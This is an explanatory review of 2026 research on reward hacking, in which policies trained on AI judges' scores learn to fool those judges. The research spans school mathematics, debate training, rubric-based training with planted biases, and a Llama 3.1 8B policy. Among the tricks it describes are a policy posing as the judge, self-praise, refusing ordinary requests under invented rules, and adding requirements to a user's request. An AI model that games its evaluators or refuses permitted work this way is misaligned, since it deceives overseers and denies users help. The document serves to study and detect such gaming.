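The 7B Qwen judge accepted errors like this one from the larger policy at step 57. In the problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, but then added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The judge scored this solution 0.82.

Wang and an AI agent read 220 answers that the judge had accepted but the program had marked wrong. The first error was a wrong plan (such as a missing step) in 127, an arithmetic slip in 54, and a misread quantity in 28. Padding did not explain why the judge accepted wrong answers. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the wrong answers it accepted were shorter on average than those it rejected, and in the other they were about the same length.

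In the first ten steps, the smaller policy got more than three-quarters of its training answers wrong, and every judge accepted some of those wrong answers. The exposure to accepted wrong answers that Lyu and colleagues had to create by fine-tuning was therefore present from the start. A filter for strange or empty answers would have removed almost none of them.

### The gap account and the judge account

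There are two explanations for how quickly and how far a policy exploits its judge. The gap account is that both depend on the difference in capability between policy and judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind take this view in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which describes reward hacking as worst when the judge is weaker than the policy. The judge account is that both depend on the judge's own accuracy, whichever policy it grades.

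If the gap account is right, a judge that works today will fail once the policy catches up with it, so developers will need a better judge for every new policy. If the judge account is right, a developer can test a judge once and expect a similar result with a stronger policy.

Wang measured the gap as

gap = logit(judge's AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy)

where logit(*x*) = ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)). A larger gap means that the judge is further ahead of the policy, so on the gap account it should resist for longer. Before running any 3B judge, but after seeing results with the 1.5B and 7B Qwen judges, he specified two pairs of combinations in which the accounts disagree. In each pair, the first combination has the larger gap but the less accurate judge.

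| Pair | Combination | Gap | Onset (halfway) | Onset (30% of the way) | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5B policy, Qwen 3B judge | 2.40 | step 26 | step 17 | 82% |
| 1 | 1.5B policy, Qwen 7B judge | 1.49 | step 90 | step 45 | 41% |
| 2 | 0.5B policy, Qwen 1.5B judge | 1.76 | step 19 | step 14 | 98% |
| 2 | 1.5B policy, Qwen 3B judge | 0.99 | step 37 | step 23 | 65% |

The onset is the step at which the false-positive rate has covered either half or 30% of the distance from its starting value to 100%. The last column gives the share of that distance it had covered over steps 101 to 150. In both pairs, the policy exploited the judge sooner and more fully in the combination with the larger gap, contrary to the gap account. In the first pair, the halfway onset came about 3.5 times sooner. The same combination in each pair has the larger gap if the gap is measured by the ratio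 of parameters instead.

### Why 12 combinations cannot settle it

The second term in the formula for the gap is constant for any one policy, so ranking the smaller policy's seven judges by gap gives the same order as ranking them by AUC. The same is true of the larger policy's five judges. Only comparisons between the two policies can distinguish the accounts, and two is a very small sample.

Across all 12 combinations, the level of exploitation had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC and −0.30 with the gap. Only the first correlation was clearly different from zero, but the 95% interval for the difference between the two reached zero, as did the interval for the corresponding difference for onset. These intervals are also too narrow because they treat the combinations as independent, when many share a judge or a policy.

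One comparison favours the gap account. The 7B Qwen judge took about 192 steps to reach the halfway mark with the smaller policy and only 90 with the larger one, as expected if a more capable policy is better at exploiting the same judge. At the 30% mark, however, the two were almost equal, at steps 49 and 45. The halfway mark also lies just above the level at which this judge's errors settled, so small differences can greatly change when a run reaches it. In addition, the grading program had misread 12 correct answers in a sample of 50 it marked wrong from the larger policy. With a more generous grading program, the judge ended up about equally exploitable by both policies.

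The judge's AUC also explains only part of the variation in exploitation. The 3B Qwen, 8B Llama and 7B OLMo judges had AUCs between 0.829 and 0.844 with the smaller policy, but exploitation ranged from 67% to 85%. These AUC results also cover only off-the-shelf judges. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge was more accurate than the original, yet easier to exploit.

The experiment also did not properly test a judge weaker than its policy, the case that most concerns supporters of the gap account. The only judge with fewer parameters than its policy, the 0.6B Qwen3 model, solved nearly as many of the held-out problems as the policy did (58.5% against 61%). It reached the 30% mark at step 18, one step after the 1.5B Qwen judge. By the end, both judges accepted nearly all wrong answers, so a gap could not have raised that rate much.

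In the 2022 experiment, the larger of two policies did not exploit its reward model more than the smaller one did, which fits the judge account. This support is limited because the experiment used learned reward models and compared only two policies.

Wang's study also covers only one kind of problem, policies of at most 1.5 billion parameters, and judges that answer with a single word without reasoning first. Wang is the only author, and an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the code, ran the training, computed the statistics and drafted the paper under his direction. He recorded a specification before each stage and lists his departures from it. This guards against choosing the analysis to suit the result, but not against a bug that affects every run.

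### A judge that solves the problem first

A few months earlier, *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) had reported the same pattern on GSM8K when a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters judged its own answers and learned from the verdicts. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou kept accuracy low by making the model answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning. When it could reason, it got 84% right, and the judge overestimated its accuracy by only about 9 points. A policy that is usually right has few wrong answers for the judge to accept, so the policy's skill limits the damage even if it doesn't determine how fast the damage grows.

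Stronger judges from the same family did not solve the problem. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge accepted 57% of the policy's wrong answers before training and 77% afterwards. A panel of three judges from different families, all of which had to agree, accepted 44% before training and 55% afterwards.

Changing the judge's procedure worked much better. The 4B judge accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers when the prompt only told it to recompute the solution, but 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before using the policy's. According to Zhou, a judge that looks at a solution first tends to drift towards its answer. A judge that commits to its own answer independently and accepts only an exact match can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false-positive rate cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems.

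The same rule makes the judge reject any correct answer to a problem it cannot solve. This hardly matters for school mathematics, but it matters when a developer trains a policy to do things the judge can't.

### Debate as a remedy

Kenton and colleagues tried to help a weaker judge by giving it an opponent's view of each solution. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a secondary-school competition. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, solved about 67% of the held-out problems. The trained model started slightly below the judge's accuracy and soon passed it.

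Each debate has two roles, and the same policy learns both:

1. Alice writes a solution, after reasoning that nobody else sees.
2. Bob reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. It votes eight times.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the rest. If six votes go to Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

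The baseline, RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), has no Bob, so Alice can gain from any mistake the judge overlooks. When Bob is present, he gains by pointing out the mistake, and he has the policy's full ability to find it.

The researchers measured exploitation by the decline in the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares its verdicts with the true labels:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

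TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong answers it rejects, FP the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN the number of correct answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that guesses scores about 0. For example, a judge that accepts 57 of 60 correct answers and 6 of 40 wrong ones has an MCC of 0.81. If training makes the wrong answers so persuasive that the judge accepts 30 of them, its MCC falls to 0.29.

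In the baseline, the judge's MCC fell steadily, and the reward rose while accuracy declined. Alice learned to insert comments in which she posed as the judge or as Bob. These appeared in about 90% of her solutions when training was 30% complete and in almost all by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With debate, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. Alice's late solutions did not show the same tricks, though she still skipped steps and sometimes called a problem flawed. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a policy trained on true labels. Debate thus closed 45% of the accuracy gap between the baseline and the true-label policy, but this figure does not measure how much it reduced hacking.

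The stable accuracy matters more than the 2 extra points, because a developer without true labels can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't reliably stop training before it declines.

The comparison rests on only eight runs: three baseline runs, four debate runs with different word limits or prompts, and one run with true labels. To keep the two debate roles balanced, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained Alice. Slower learning alone would delay exploitation, so it may account for part of the apparent protection. A baseline with the same reduced learning rate would separate this effect from the effect of debate.

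### When debate works

Debate gives Bob a reason to exploit the judge too. In early experiments without a word limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left him less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training without such restrictions will probably lead to judge hacking. They also cite concurrent work by Wells and colleagues on easier problems, in which debate raised accuracy but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

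Telling Bob to be honest and confirm correct solutions did not help. He ended up behaving the same way as when he was told to make the strongest case against Alice, because his reward depended only on the judge's votes. He often conceded early in training but rarely did later.

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. In the baseline, Alice exploited this judge faster than she had exploited the normal one. Adding Bob slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting Alice reply to him slowed it further, so that accuracy nearly matched that of the normal judge with a single critique. However, the arguments were poor. Bob invented quotations, and Alice responded with accusations and text in capital letters.

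Kenton and colleagues' result with the weakened judge fits both accounts of judge hacking, because turning off the judge's reasoning widened the gap between judge and policy but also made the judge less accurate. To tell the two accounts apart, they would have to train policies of different strengths against the same judge, as Wang began to do on a much smaller scale.

Other remedies did not help. The policy exploited the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions than when it saw only one, because the comparing judge chose partly on grounds other than correctness. Requiring Alice to write short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and eventually led to worse hacking. Using a fixed model as the critic, instead of training Bob alongside Alice, did no better than the baseline.

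Policies also began exploiting the judge earlier when they were trained on fewer problems. With a fifth of the data, policies trained on true labels did much worse on new problems than on the training problems, but tricks that fooled the judge carried over more easily. The researchers suggest that the judge's weaknesses are similar from one question to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific. A policy could therefore learn a trick from a few exploitable problems in a large training set and use it on the rest.

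In a last experiment, they trained Bob with true labels while Alice's solutions came from a fixed model. Bob learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones fairly well when they rewarded him for classifying the solutions himself, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. They suspect that the judge was either too inconsistent to provide a useful training signal or too hard to persuade.

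## Rubric-based training with biases planted in the judge

Researchers could tell when a policy was fooling its judge on mathematics problems because every problem had a known answer. A program can't check medical advice, a short story or a letter written to detailed instructions in this way. For these tasks, developers increasingly use rubric-based training, in which an AI judge marks each answer against a list of criteria, usually written for that prompt, and the marks become the reward.

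### How a rubric becomes a reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual calculation. The judge reads the prompt, the answer and the whole rubric, and returns a yes or no for each criterion. A program then computes

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Suppose a patient asks about a headache after a fall. The rubric gives 5 points for advising urgent care if confusion or vomiting starts, 3 for asking about blood-thinning drugs, and 2 for plain language. An answer that meets only the first and last criteria earns 7 of the 10 points, for a score of 0.7. A criterion can also describe a fault, and an answer earns those points by avoiding it.

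The method spread because people can write criteria for almost any subject and because, unlike with a single overall score, developers can see exactly which qualities are rewarded. For example, physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics for 5,000 medical conversations. But large training sets also contain many generic criteria. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, point out that a policy that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary can satisfy "well-organized" on every prompt, whatever the answer says.

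### Do judges follow their own rubrics?

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested whether a judge's overall verdict follows from its marks on the separate criteria. Four judges compared answers to the Arena-Hard-Auto questions on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. Each mark used a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". The researchers fitted a regression for each judge:

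overall verdict = constant + sum of (weight × mark on each criterion) + error

A second version added squares and products of the marks, in case the judge combined them in a more complicated way. The measure, called schematic adherence, is the higher of the two versions' R² values, the share of the variation in overall verdicts that the marks account for.

| Judge | Unexplained variation |
|---|---|
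| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

These figures probably overstate the problem. The prompt told judges to weight the criteria to suit each question, so safety might matter most for a question about medicines and style for a poem request. The regression uses one set of weights for all questions, so it would leave some variation unexplained even if a judge followed this instruction perfectly. The DeepSeek figures are also flawed because the program failed to extract between 8% and 40% of that judge's marks, depending on the setting, and recorded each failure as "no preference". None of the four judges is newer than early 2025.

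Feuer and colleagues also found correlations above 0.93 between most of the criteria and concluded that judges barely distinguish them. The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because the models compared ranged from one with 125 million parameters to GPT-4, and a much better model will usually be better on every criterion.

In rubric-based training, a program computes the reward by adding up the judge's marks for each criterion, so any overall verdict the judge gives has no effect. Errors in the marks still change the reward. If the judge credits a criterion because the answer sounds confident, the program adds the undeserved points.

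### Making the bias visible

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, treat a judge's score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Reward hacking, in these terms, means that the average bias in the scores rises during training while average true quality stays level or falls. A developer sees only the sum of average quality and average bias. If that sum rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the policy may have improved, or it may have learned to exploit the judge's biases. A real judge has many biases that could account for the rise.

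The researchers' solution, an environment called CHERRL, adds a bias of known size to the score:

training reward = ordinary judge's score + α × *b*

A second judge checks for one chosen feature, and *b* is 1 if it detects the feature and 0 otherwise. The ordinary score runs from 0 to 1 and α is 0.5 in the main experiments, so the feature is worth as much as half the rubric. Subtracting the ordinary score from the training reward leaves only the bonus, so an average difference of 0.10 means that 20% of the answers received the bonus.

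Wang and colleagues call the ordinary score "clean", meaning only that it contains no planted bias. Two of the researchers marked answers from 24 sampled training steps with the same rubrics, and their marks differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average. This average doesn't show whether the judge's errors are random or favour certain kinds of answer.

The policy was Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and Qwen3.5-27B filled both judging roles. The researchers trained the policy with GRPO on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of writing instructions, and planted one of four biases at a time:

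- **Lexical:** certain words, such as "empower" on VerInstruct or a closing "feel free" on HealthBench.
- **Tone:** blessings and other warm or reassuring closing phrases.
- **Self-praise:** a remark that the answer is good or meets the user's needs.
- **Format:** a fixed layout, such as exactly three headed sections.

They dated the onset of hacking to the step when the average bonus reached a set threshold and the feature also appeared in a minimum share of high-scoring answers, those with a training reward of at least 0.99 out of a possible 1.5. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds, with the bonus threshold between 0.08 and 0.12 and the minimum share between 15% and 30%, and took the step that came up most often. Six of the eight combinations of dataset and bias led to hacking.

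| Dataset and bias | Onset | Range over the 12 combinations | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | step 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench, lexical | step 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct, lexical | step 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct, format | step 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | step 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | step 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

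The tone bias on VerInstruct and the format bias on HealthBench produced no hacking. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy produced the favored features too rarely on those tasks to be rewarded for them before training ended.

### What the hacking cost

The next table gives each trained model's score on a benchmark close to its training task. Models trained on HealthBench were tested on HealthBench, and those trained on VerInstruct were tested on IFBench, where a program can check whether responses follow the instructions.

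| Training | HealthBench | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 42.8 | 31.7 |
| No planted bias | 47.4 | 33.3 |
| Lexical bias | 44.4 | 27.3 |
| Tone bias | 43.2 | – |
| Format bias | – | 27.3 |
| Self-praise bias | 36.1 | 23.7 |

On HealthBench, the model gained 4.6 points when trained without a planted bias. When the judge gave a bonus for self-praise, the model finished 6.7 points below its starting score. With the lexical and tone biases it finished slightly above that score, so a policy can exploit its judge and still improve. On IFBench, all three biased runs ended below the starting model. Self-praise did the most damage on both datasets even though the model began exploiting it last, so the absence of exploitation in the first 400 steps did not mean the rest of the run would be free of it.

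A general benchmark would have missed some of this. The model trained on VerInstruct with a bonus for self-praise scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares pairs of answers, compared with 8.5 for the model trained without a planted bias. Wang and colleagues suggest that the habits the model had learned also scored higher with the benchmark's judge.

### How soon a policy finds a bias

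Wang and colleagues distinguish a bias's discoverability, which is how soon hacking begins, from its exploitability, which is how fast hacking spreads afterwards. They explain discoverability by how often the rewarded feature occurs in answers that are good anyway, meaning those with a clean score above 0.5. They measure this with an odds ratio over the first 60 steps, before any hacking begins.

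Suppose the policy writes 200 answers, and some of them praise themselves:

| | Self-praise | No self-praise | Odds of self-praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 8 | 92 | 8/92 = 0.087 |
| Poor answers | 14 | 86 | 14/86 = 0.163 |

For self-praise on VerInstruct, the odds ratio is 0.087/0.163, or 0.53. A ratio above 1 means that a feature is more common in good answers than in poor ones, so self-praise is less common in good answers. The proposed mechanism is that training makes good answers more probable, along with whatever features they contain. A feature with a high ratio therefore spreads early, while one with a low ratio has to spread against the pressure for good answers.

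Onsets tended to come later when the odds ratio was low. The rank correlation over the six runs is −0.83 (p = 0.06), but it weakens to −0.4 without the two self-praise runs. The researchers also repeated two of the settings, the lexical bias on HealthBench and the format bias on VerInstruct, with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. At both bonuses, the lexical bias had the lower odds ratio but the earlier onset, which contradicts their report that the relationship held. With a bonus of 0.3, the lexical bias had an odds ratio of 0.79 and an onset at step 133, compared with 0.88 and step 316 for the format bias.

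The proposed mechanism also seems too weak to delay hacking by hundreds of steps. In the example above, 36% of the self-praising answers are good, compared with 52% of the others. Even if every good answer scored 1 and every poor one 0, self-praising answers would score about 0.15 lower on average for quality but receive a bonus of 0.5, so training would favor self-praise from the start.

The rarity of a feature is a more likely cause of the delay. Two features can have the same odds ratio even if one appears in half of all answers and the other in one in a thousand. Lyu and colleagues include this frequency in their exposure measure, and Wang and colleagues use it to explain the two settings without hacking. Comparing the six onsets with how often the untrained policy wrote each feature would test this directly.

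### How fast it spreads

Once hacking began, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps in every run except the one with the format bias. To find out why, Wang and colleagues prompted the untrained policy to produce each feature, 300 times per bias. It succeeded in 100% of attempts for the lexical bias, 98.7% for tone and 95% for self-praise, but only 66% for format. They conclude that a policy exploits a bias slowly when the pattern is hard for it to produce.

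The size of the bonus had little effect on how fast a feature spread after it reached 20% of answers. The format feature took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. On HealthBench, the lexical feature reached 20% at step 139 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 80 with a bonus of 1.0, but the rise from 20% to 60% took 20 to 30 steps in both cases. The explanation is plausible, though it rests on a single slow case.

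### Dating the onset from training logs

A developer who trains against an ordinary judge has no clean score to compare with the judge's score. Wang and colleagues therefore built an agent that looks for hacking in data the developer does have, namely the prompts, rubrics, answers and training rewards from each step. The agent compares early answers with late ones, guesses at a shortcut the model may be using, counts how often it occurs at several points in training, and narrows the search to the steps where the count rises.

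With Qwen3.5-plus as its model, the agent's estimate was 4 to 16 steps from the reference onset in five of the six runs. In the format run, where the feature spread gradually, its estimate was 82 steps late but still within the range of plausible onsets. Its average error was 20 steps. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, had an average error of 33 steps with the same Qwen model and 46 with Claude Opus, so the search procedure seems to matter more than the strength of the model. A simpler monitor, which read the policy's reasoning and answers at 16 fixed steps without comparing them over time, found no hacking in three of the six runs.

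The agent worked on complete logs after training had finished. It can identify which earlier version of the policy a developer should go back to, but Wang and colleagues did not test it as an alarm during training. All six logs contained hacking, so the results don't show how often it would raise a false alarm on a run without hacking. It also sometimes dated the onset correctly but misidentified the cause. For the tone bias, a version with a different Qwen model dated the onset to within 15 steps but attributed it to growing wordiness. A developer who responded by penalising length would have left the tone bias in place.

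### Does a planted bias behave like a natural one?

Reward and quality also diverge when no bias has been planted in the judge. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had both GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the model's answers to separate test questions. The score Sonnet gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave climbed to 72%. On science questions, Sonnet's score for the model had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600.

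Natural errors are much less uniform than a planted bonus, however. CHERRL pays the same large amount for one feature on every question. Mahmoud and colleagues examined 53,447 cases in which a training judge credited a criterion that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected. They fell into three groups of similar size:

- In 36% of cases the criterion asked for several things and the answer supplied only some of them.
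- In 35% the judge credited something that the answer only implied or left out.
- In 29% the answer was on the right topic but did not make the required point.

Such answers need not share a repeated phrase that an auditor could count, yet the errors still grew with training. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the judge had newly credited since the previous check and measured the share that the three models unanimously found to be wrongly credited. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

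Their alternative to searching the logs needs no second judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and a program then measures how much less probable the same answers are without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to do what the rubric asks without seeing it. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the difference stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the three models' own score. The training reward kept rising almost to the end, so it did not indicate when to stop.

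CHERRL also treats the rubric as the standard of quality, but a real rubric may be a poor one. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained under GPT-OSS-120B with its untrained version. When the three strong models judged by the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, but when they judged overall quality without it, they preferred the untrained one on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% for being correct or leaving something out. This evidence is correlational, and the judges without a rubric have biases too, but it suggests that a clean score like CHERRL's could rise while answers get worse.

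Some fixes therefore target the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defective criteria before training, and *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives priority to criteria that a program can check. Yang and colleagues keep the rubric unchanged but ignore a random 30% to 50% of its criteria at each step, so that no single criterion is rewarded every time. Late in training, this raised the average score Sonnet gave the 8-billion-parameter policy from 50.4% to about 57% on science questions and from 28.2% to as much as 30.1% on medical ones. Scores still declined, but more slowly. The method would probably do little against a bonus like CHERRL's, which the judge adds whichever criteria are in use.

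## An 8-billion-parameter model that learned to fool larger judges

In the rubric experiments, stronger models could still detect when a policy had begun to fool a weaker judge. Researchers at Meta and Yale University reported in March 2026 that this safeguard can also fail. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on a small judge's scores. The model learned to refuse ordinary requests in a way that a judge many times its size rated as excellent, and its answers scored almost as well on a public benchmark that used a different judge.

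### A strong judge and its imitators

Like the 2022 work on reward-model overoptimisation, the experiment takes one strong model's verdicts as the truth. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI with about 120 billion parameters. It scored answers from 0 to 9, mainly for how closely they carried out the user's instruction. The experiment had three stages:

1. The gold judge scored answers from a large collection of preference data.
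2. Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned to give the same scores.
3. Three policies (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B) learned by reinforcement learning from the scores of one of these smaller judges.

The gold judge graded the policies' answers to test prompts at intervals, so the researchers could compare its scores with those of the judge used in training. The gold judge's scores did not affect the reward.

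Some of the smaller judges read the instruction and the answer and output only a score. The others, called reasoning judges, wrote out an analysis first. The 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge wrote 982 tokens on average. The non-reasoning judges learned only from the gold judge's scores. The reasoning judges first learned to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning (distillation), then trained with GRPO, which rewarded them for matching the gold judge's verdicts.

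Policies had tried to manipulate the judge in preliminary runs, so the researchers marked where each answer began and ended in the judge's prompt. They also instructed the judge to treat any answer written to manipulate the score as very poor.

### Judges that print only a number

Every policy trained on a non-reasoning judge was exploiting it by the end. Most earned the maximum score of 9 from the training judge, while their scores from the gold judge rose for a time and then fell. With larger training judges, the gold scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell even with the largest judge, which had 14 billion parameters. In Wang's experiment on school mathematics, larger judges within a family were also harder to exploit.

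The researchers tried two ways to stop the policy from exploiting that judge. First, they penalised the Llama policy for drifting from its starting point, but it exploited the judge at all four penalty strengths they tried, from 0.001 to 0.1. They also had the gold judge write a rubric for each instruction, and gave the rubrics to the smaller judge during its own training and the policy's. The rubrics raised an untrained Qwen3 14B's agreement with the gold judge from 41.7 to 60.9, on a scale where 100 is perfect, but raised the trained version's only from 87.8 to 89.7. Policies exploited the trained judge in the same way as before.

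### Judges that reason first

Policies trained on the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges also reached nearly the maximum reward, but this time the gold judge, which had exposed all the earlier policies, rated them as improving too. Its scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

The researchers then read roughly 100 outputs from the Llama policy and found the same strategy throughout. It refused the request, invented a rule that forbade exactly what the user had asked for, and praised the refusal as correct. In one case, the user wanted a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success. The gold judge accepted the invented rule as real, reasoned that it forbade the essay, and gave the refusal a 9.

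Refusals may be well suited to such a trick because they are sometimes the right answer. Chatbots do operate under rules, and a judge given only the instruction and the answer can't check a claim that those rules forbid the request. The pattern also fits any request, so the policy can use it without getting better at essays, code or anything else.

The gold judge's prompt already warned about manipulation, and OpenAI had trained the model with such attacks in mind. After finding the trick, the researchers changed the prompt's format, content and structure, described the trick in the prompt, and added rules to the system message, which a model should prioritize over other text. None of these changes made the judge detect the trick.

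gpt-oss-120b is a fairly good judge of ordinary answers. Mahmoud and colleagues found that it agreed with the majority verdict of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 about 92% of the time on whether an untrained policy's answers met rubric criteria, for both medical and science questions.

### What the reasoning judges had copied

The researchers trained more judges to find out why these policies did so well with the gold judge. Judge sizes are in billions of parameters.

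| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' scores from the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell by the end |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell by the end |
| 4B, reasoning, GRPO only | 85.1 | Fell by the end |
| 8B, reasoning, GRPO only | 86.0 | Fell by the end |
| 8B, short reasoning (43 tokens) | 79.9 | Severe exploitation |
| 8B, medium reasoning (200 tokens) | 86.0 | Better, but below full reasoning |
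| 4B, full reasoning, distilled | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, full reasoning, distilled (982 tokens) | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The agreement figure for the two 14B judges is Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. The researchers call the other figures only "agreement", so small differences between the two groups may mean little. Within the second group, the 8B judge trained only with GRPO and the distilled 4B judge agreed with the gold judge about equally well (86.0 and 85.9). Yet policies trained against the 8B judge ended with poor scores from the gold judge, while those trained against the 4B judge ended with high ones. A judge's agreement score on ordinary answers therefore did not predict how the gold judge would score a policy trained against it.

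The difference came from distillation, which gave the judge access to the gold judge's reasoning as well as its verdicts. The researchers conclude that a judge needs this access to be effective in training, and that such detailed supervision may be critical. Longer reasoning also seemed to help, although the judge with short reasoning had fewer training examples (about 125,000, compared with 164,000 for full reasoning). Even with distillation, policies trained on a 1.7B reasoning judge still declined, though they fared better than those trained on its non-reasoning counterpart.

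The same results have a less favourable explanation. A judge that learns to reason like the gold judge may also learn its mistakes. A policy that exploits those mistakes will then raise its gold score too. When the judge is a poor copy, the policy finds flaws that the gold judge doesn't share, so exploiting them doesn't fool the gold judge. Gupta and Joshi favour this explanation, writing that reasoning judges "moved the hacking to the gold judge". Wang attributes the high scores only "partly" to manipulative outputs.

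Gold scores can't show which explanation is right, because the policies are fooling the gold judge. People could find out by grading the policies' answers from several points in training. If the human grades rose during the first 700 steps, the policies learned something useful from the reasoning judges before discovering the trick. If not, distillation only gave the policies a better judge to practise fooling.

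### The same trick on Arena-Hard

The researchers next entered the Llama policy in Arena-Hard-V2, a successor to the benchmark on which a constant answer had beaten real chatbots in 2024. The new benchmark has 250 creative-writing prompts and 500 difficult ones, including programming and mathematics problems. It differed from the training in that the prompts came from another source, the judge was GPT-4.1, and the judge compared two answers instead of scoring one. Each system competed against Gemini 2.0 Flash on creative writing and OpenAI's o3-mini on the difficult prompts.

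They also trained a second version of the policy on pairwise verdicts. For each prompt the policy wrote a group of answers, and an 8B reasoning judge compared every answer with every other:

reward = number of other answers it beats / (size of the group − 1)

A group of eight answers contains 28 pairs, and judging them all made training take about six times as long. Developers usually track progress by the average reward, but here every win for one answer is a loss for another, so the average in a group stays constant however the policy changes. The researchers had to compare the policy with GPT-4o on test prompts instead.

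| System | Creative writing | Difficult prompts | Creative writing, unadjusted | Difficult prompts, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% | 89.3% | 80.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pairwise training | 90.8% | 86.2% | 99.2% | 97.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pointwise training | 89.6% | 39.1% | 85.6% | 34.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% | 88.8% | 70.1% |

The first two columns include style control, a statistical adjustment for features such as length and formatting. With this adjustment, the pairwise version's scores were within the margin of error of o3's, one of the strongest models of 2025. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, a much larger model from the same Llama generation, scored 36.4% and 8.2%. Style control lowered the pairwise version's scores by 8 and 11 points but raised the pointwise version's by 4 and 5, so it did not reliably expose either version.

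The pairwise version had learned a different trick. It restated the user's request with extra requirements that its own answer met, and it repeatedly praised that answer. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own and mark down the other answer for not meeting them. A person comparing the answer with the original request can see that the user never asked for the extra requirements.

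Reinforcement learning on a small judge's scores was enough to produce these answers, even though the policies had never trained on GPT-4.1's verdicts. The constant answer of 2024, by contrast, was deliberately designed to fool a benchmark.

Only the policies that started from Llama 3.1 8B did this well on Arena-Hard. The Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 policies did worse despite training on the same pointwise judges, and the researchers suspect that the starting models explain the difference. The pointwise version scored 39.1% on difficult prompts, far below its 89.6% on creative writing, though the two sets have different opponents.

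GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so they may share weaknesses that another company's models lack. Arena-Hard also supports Gemini 2.5 as a judge, but the researchers chose GPT-4.1 because it gives more reproducible results. Both OpenAI judges date from 2025, so the experiment doesn't show whether judges released in 2026 would accept these answers.

### Agreement without quality

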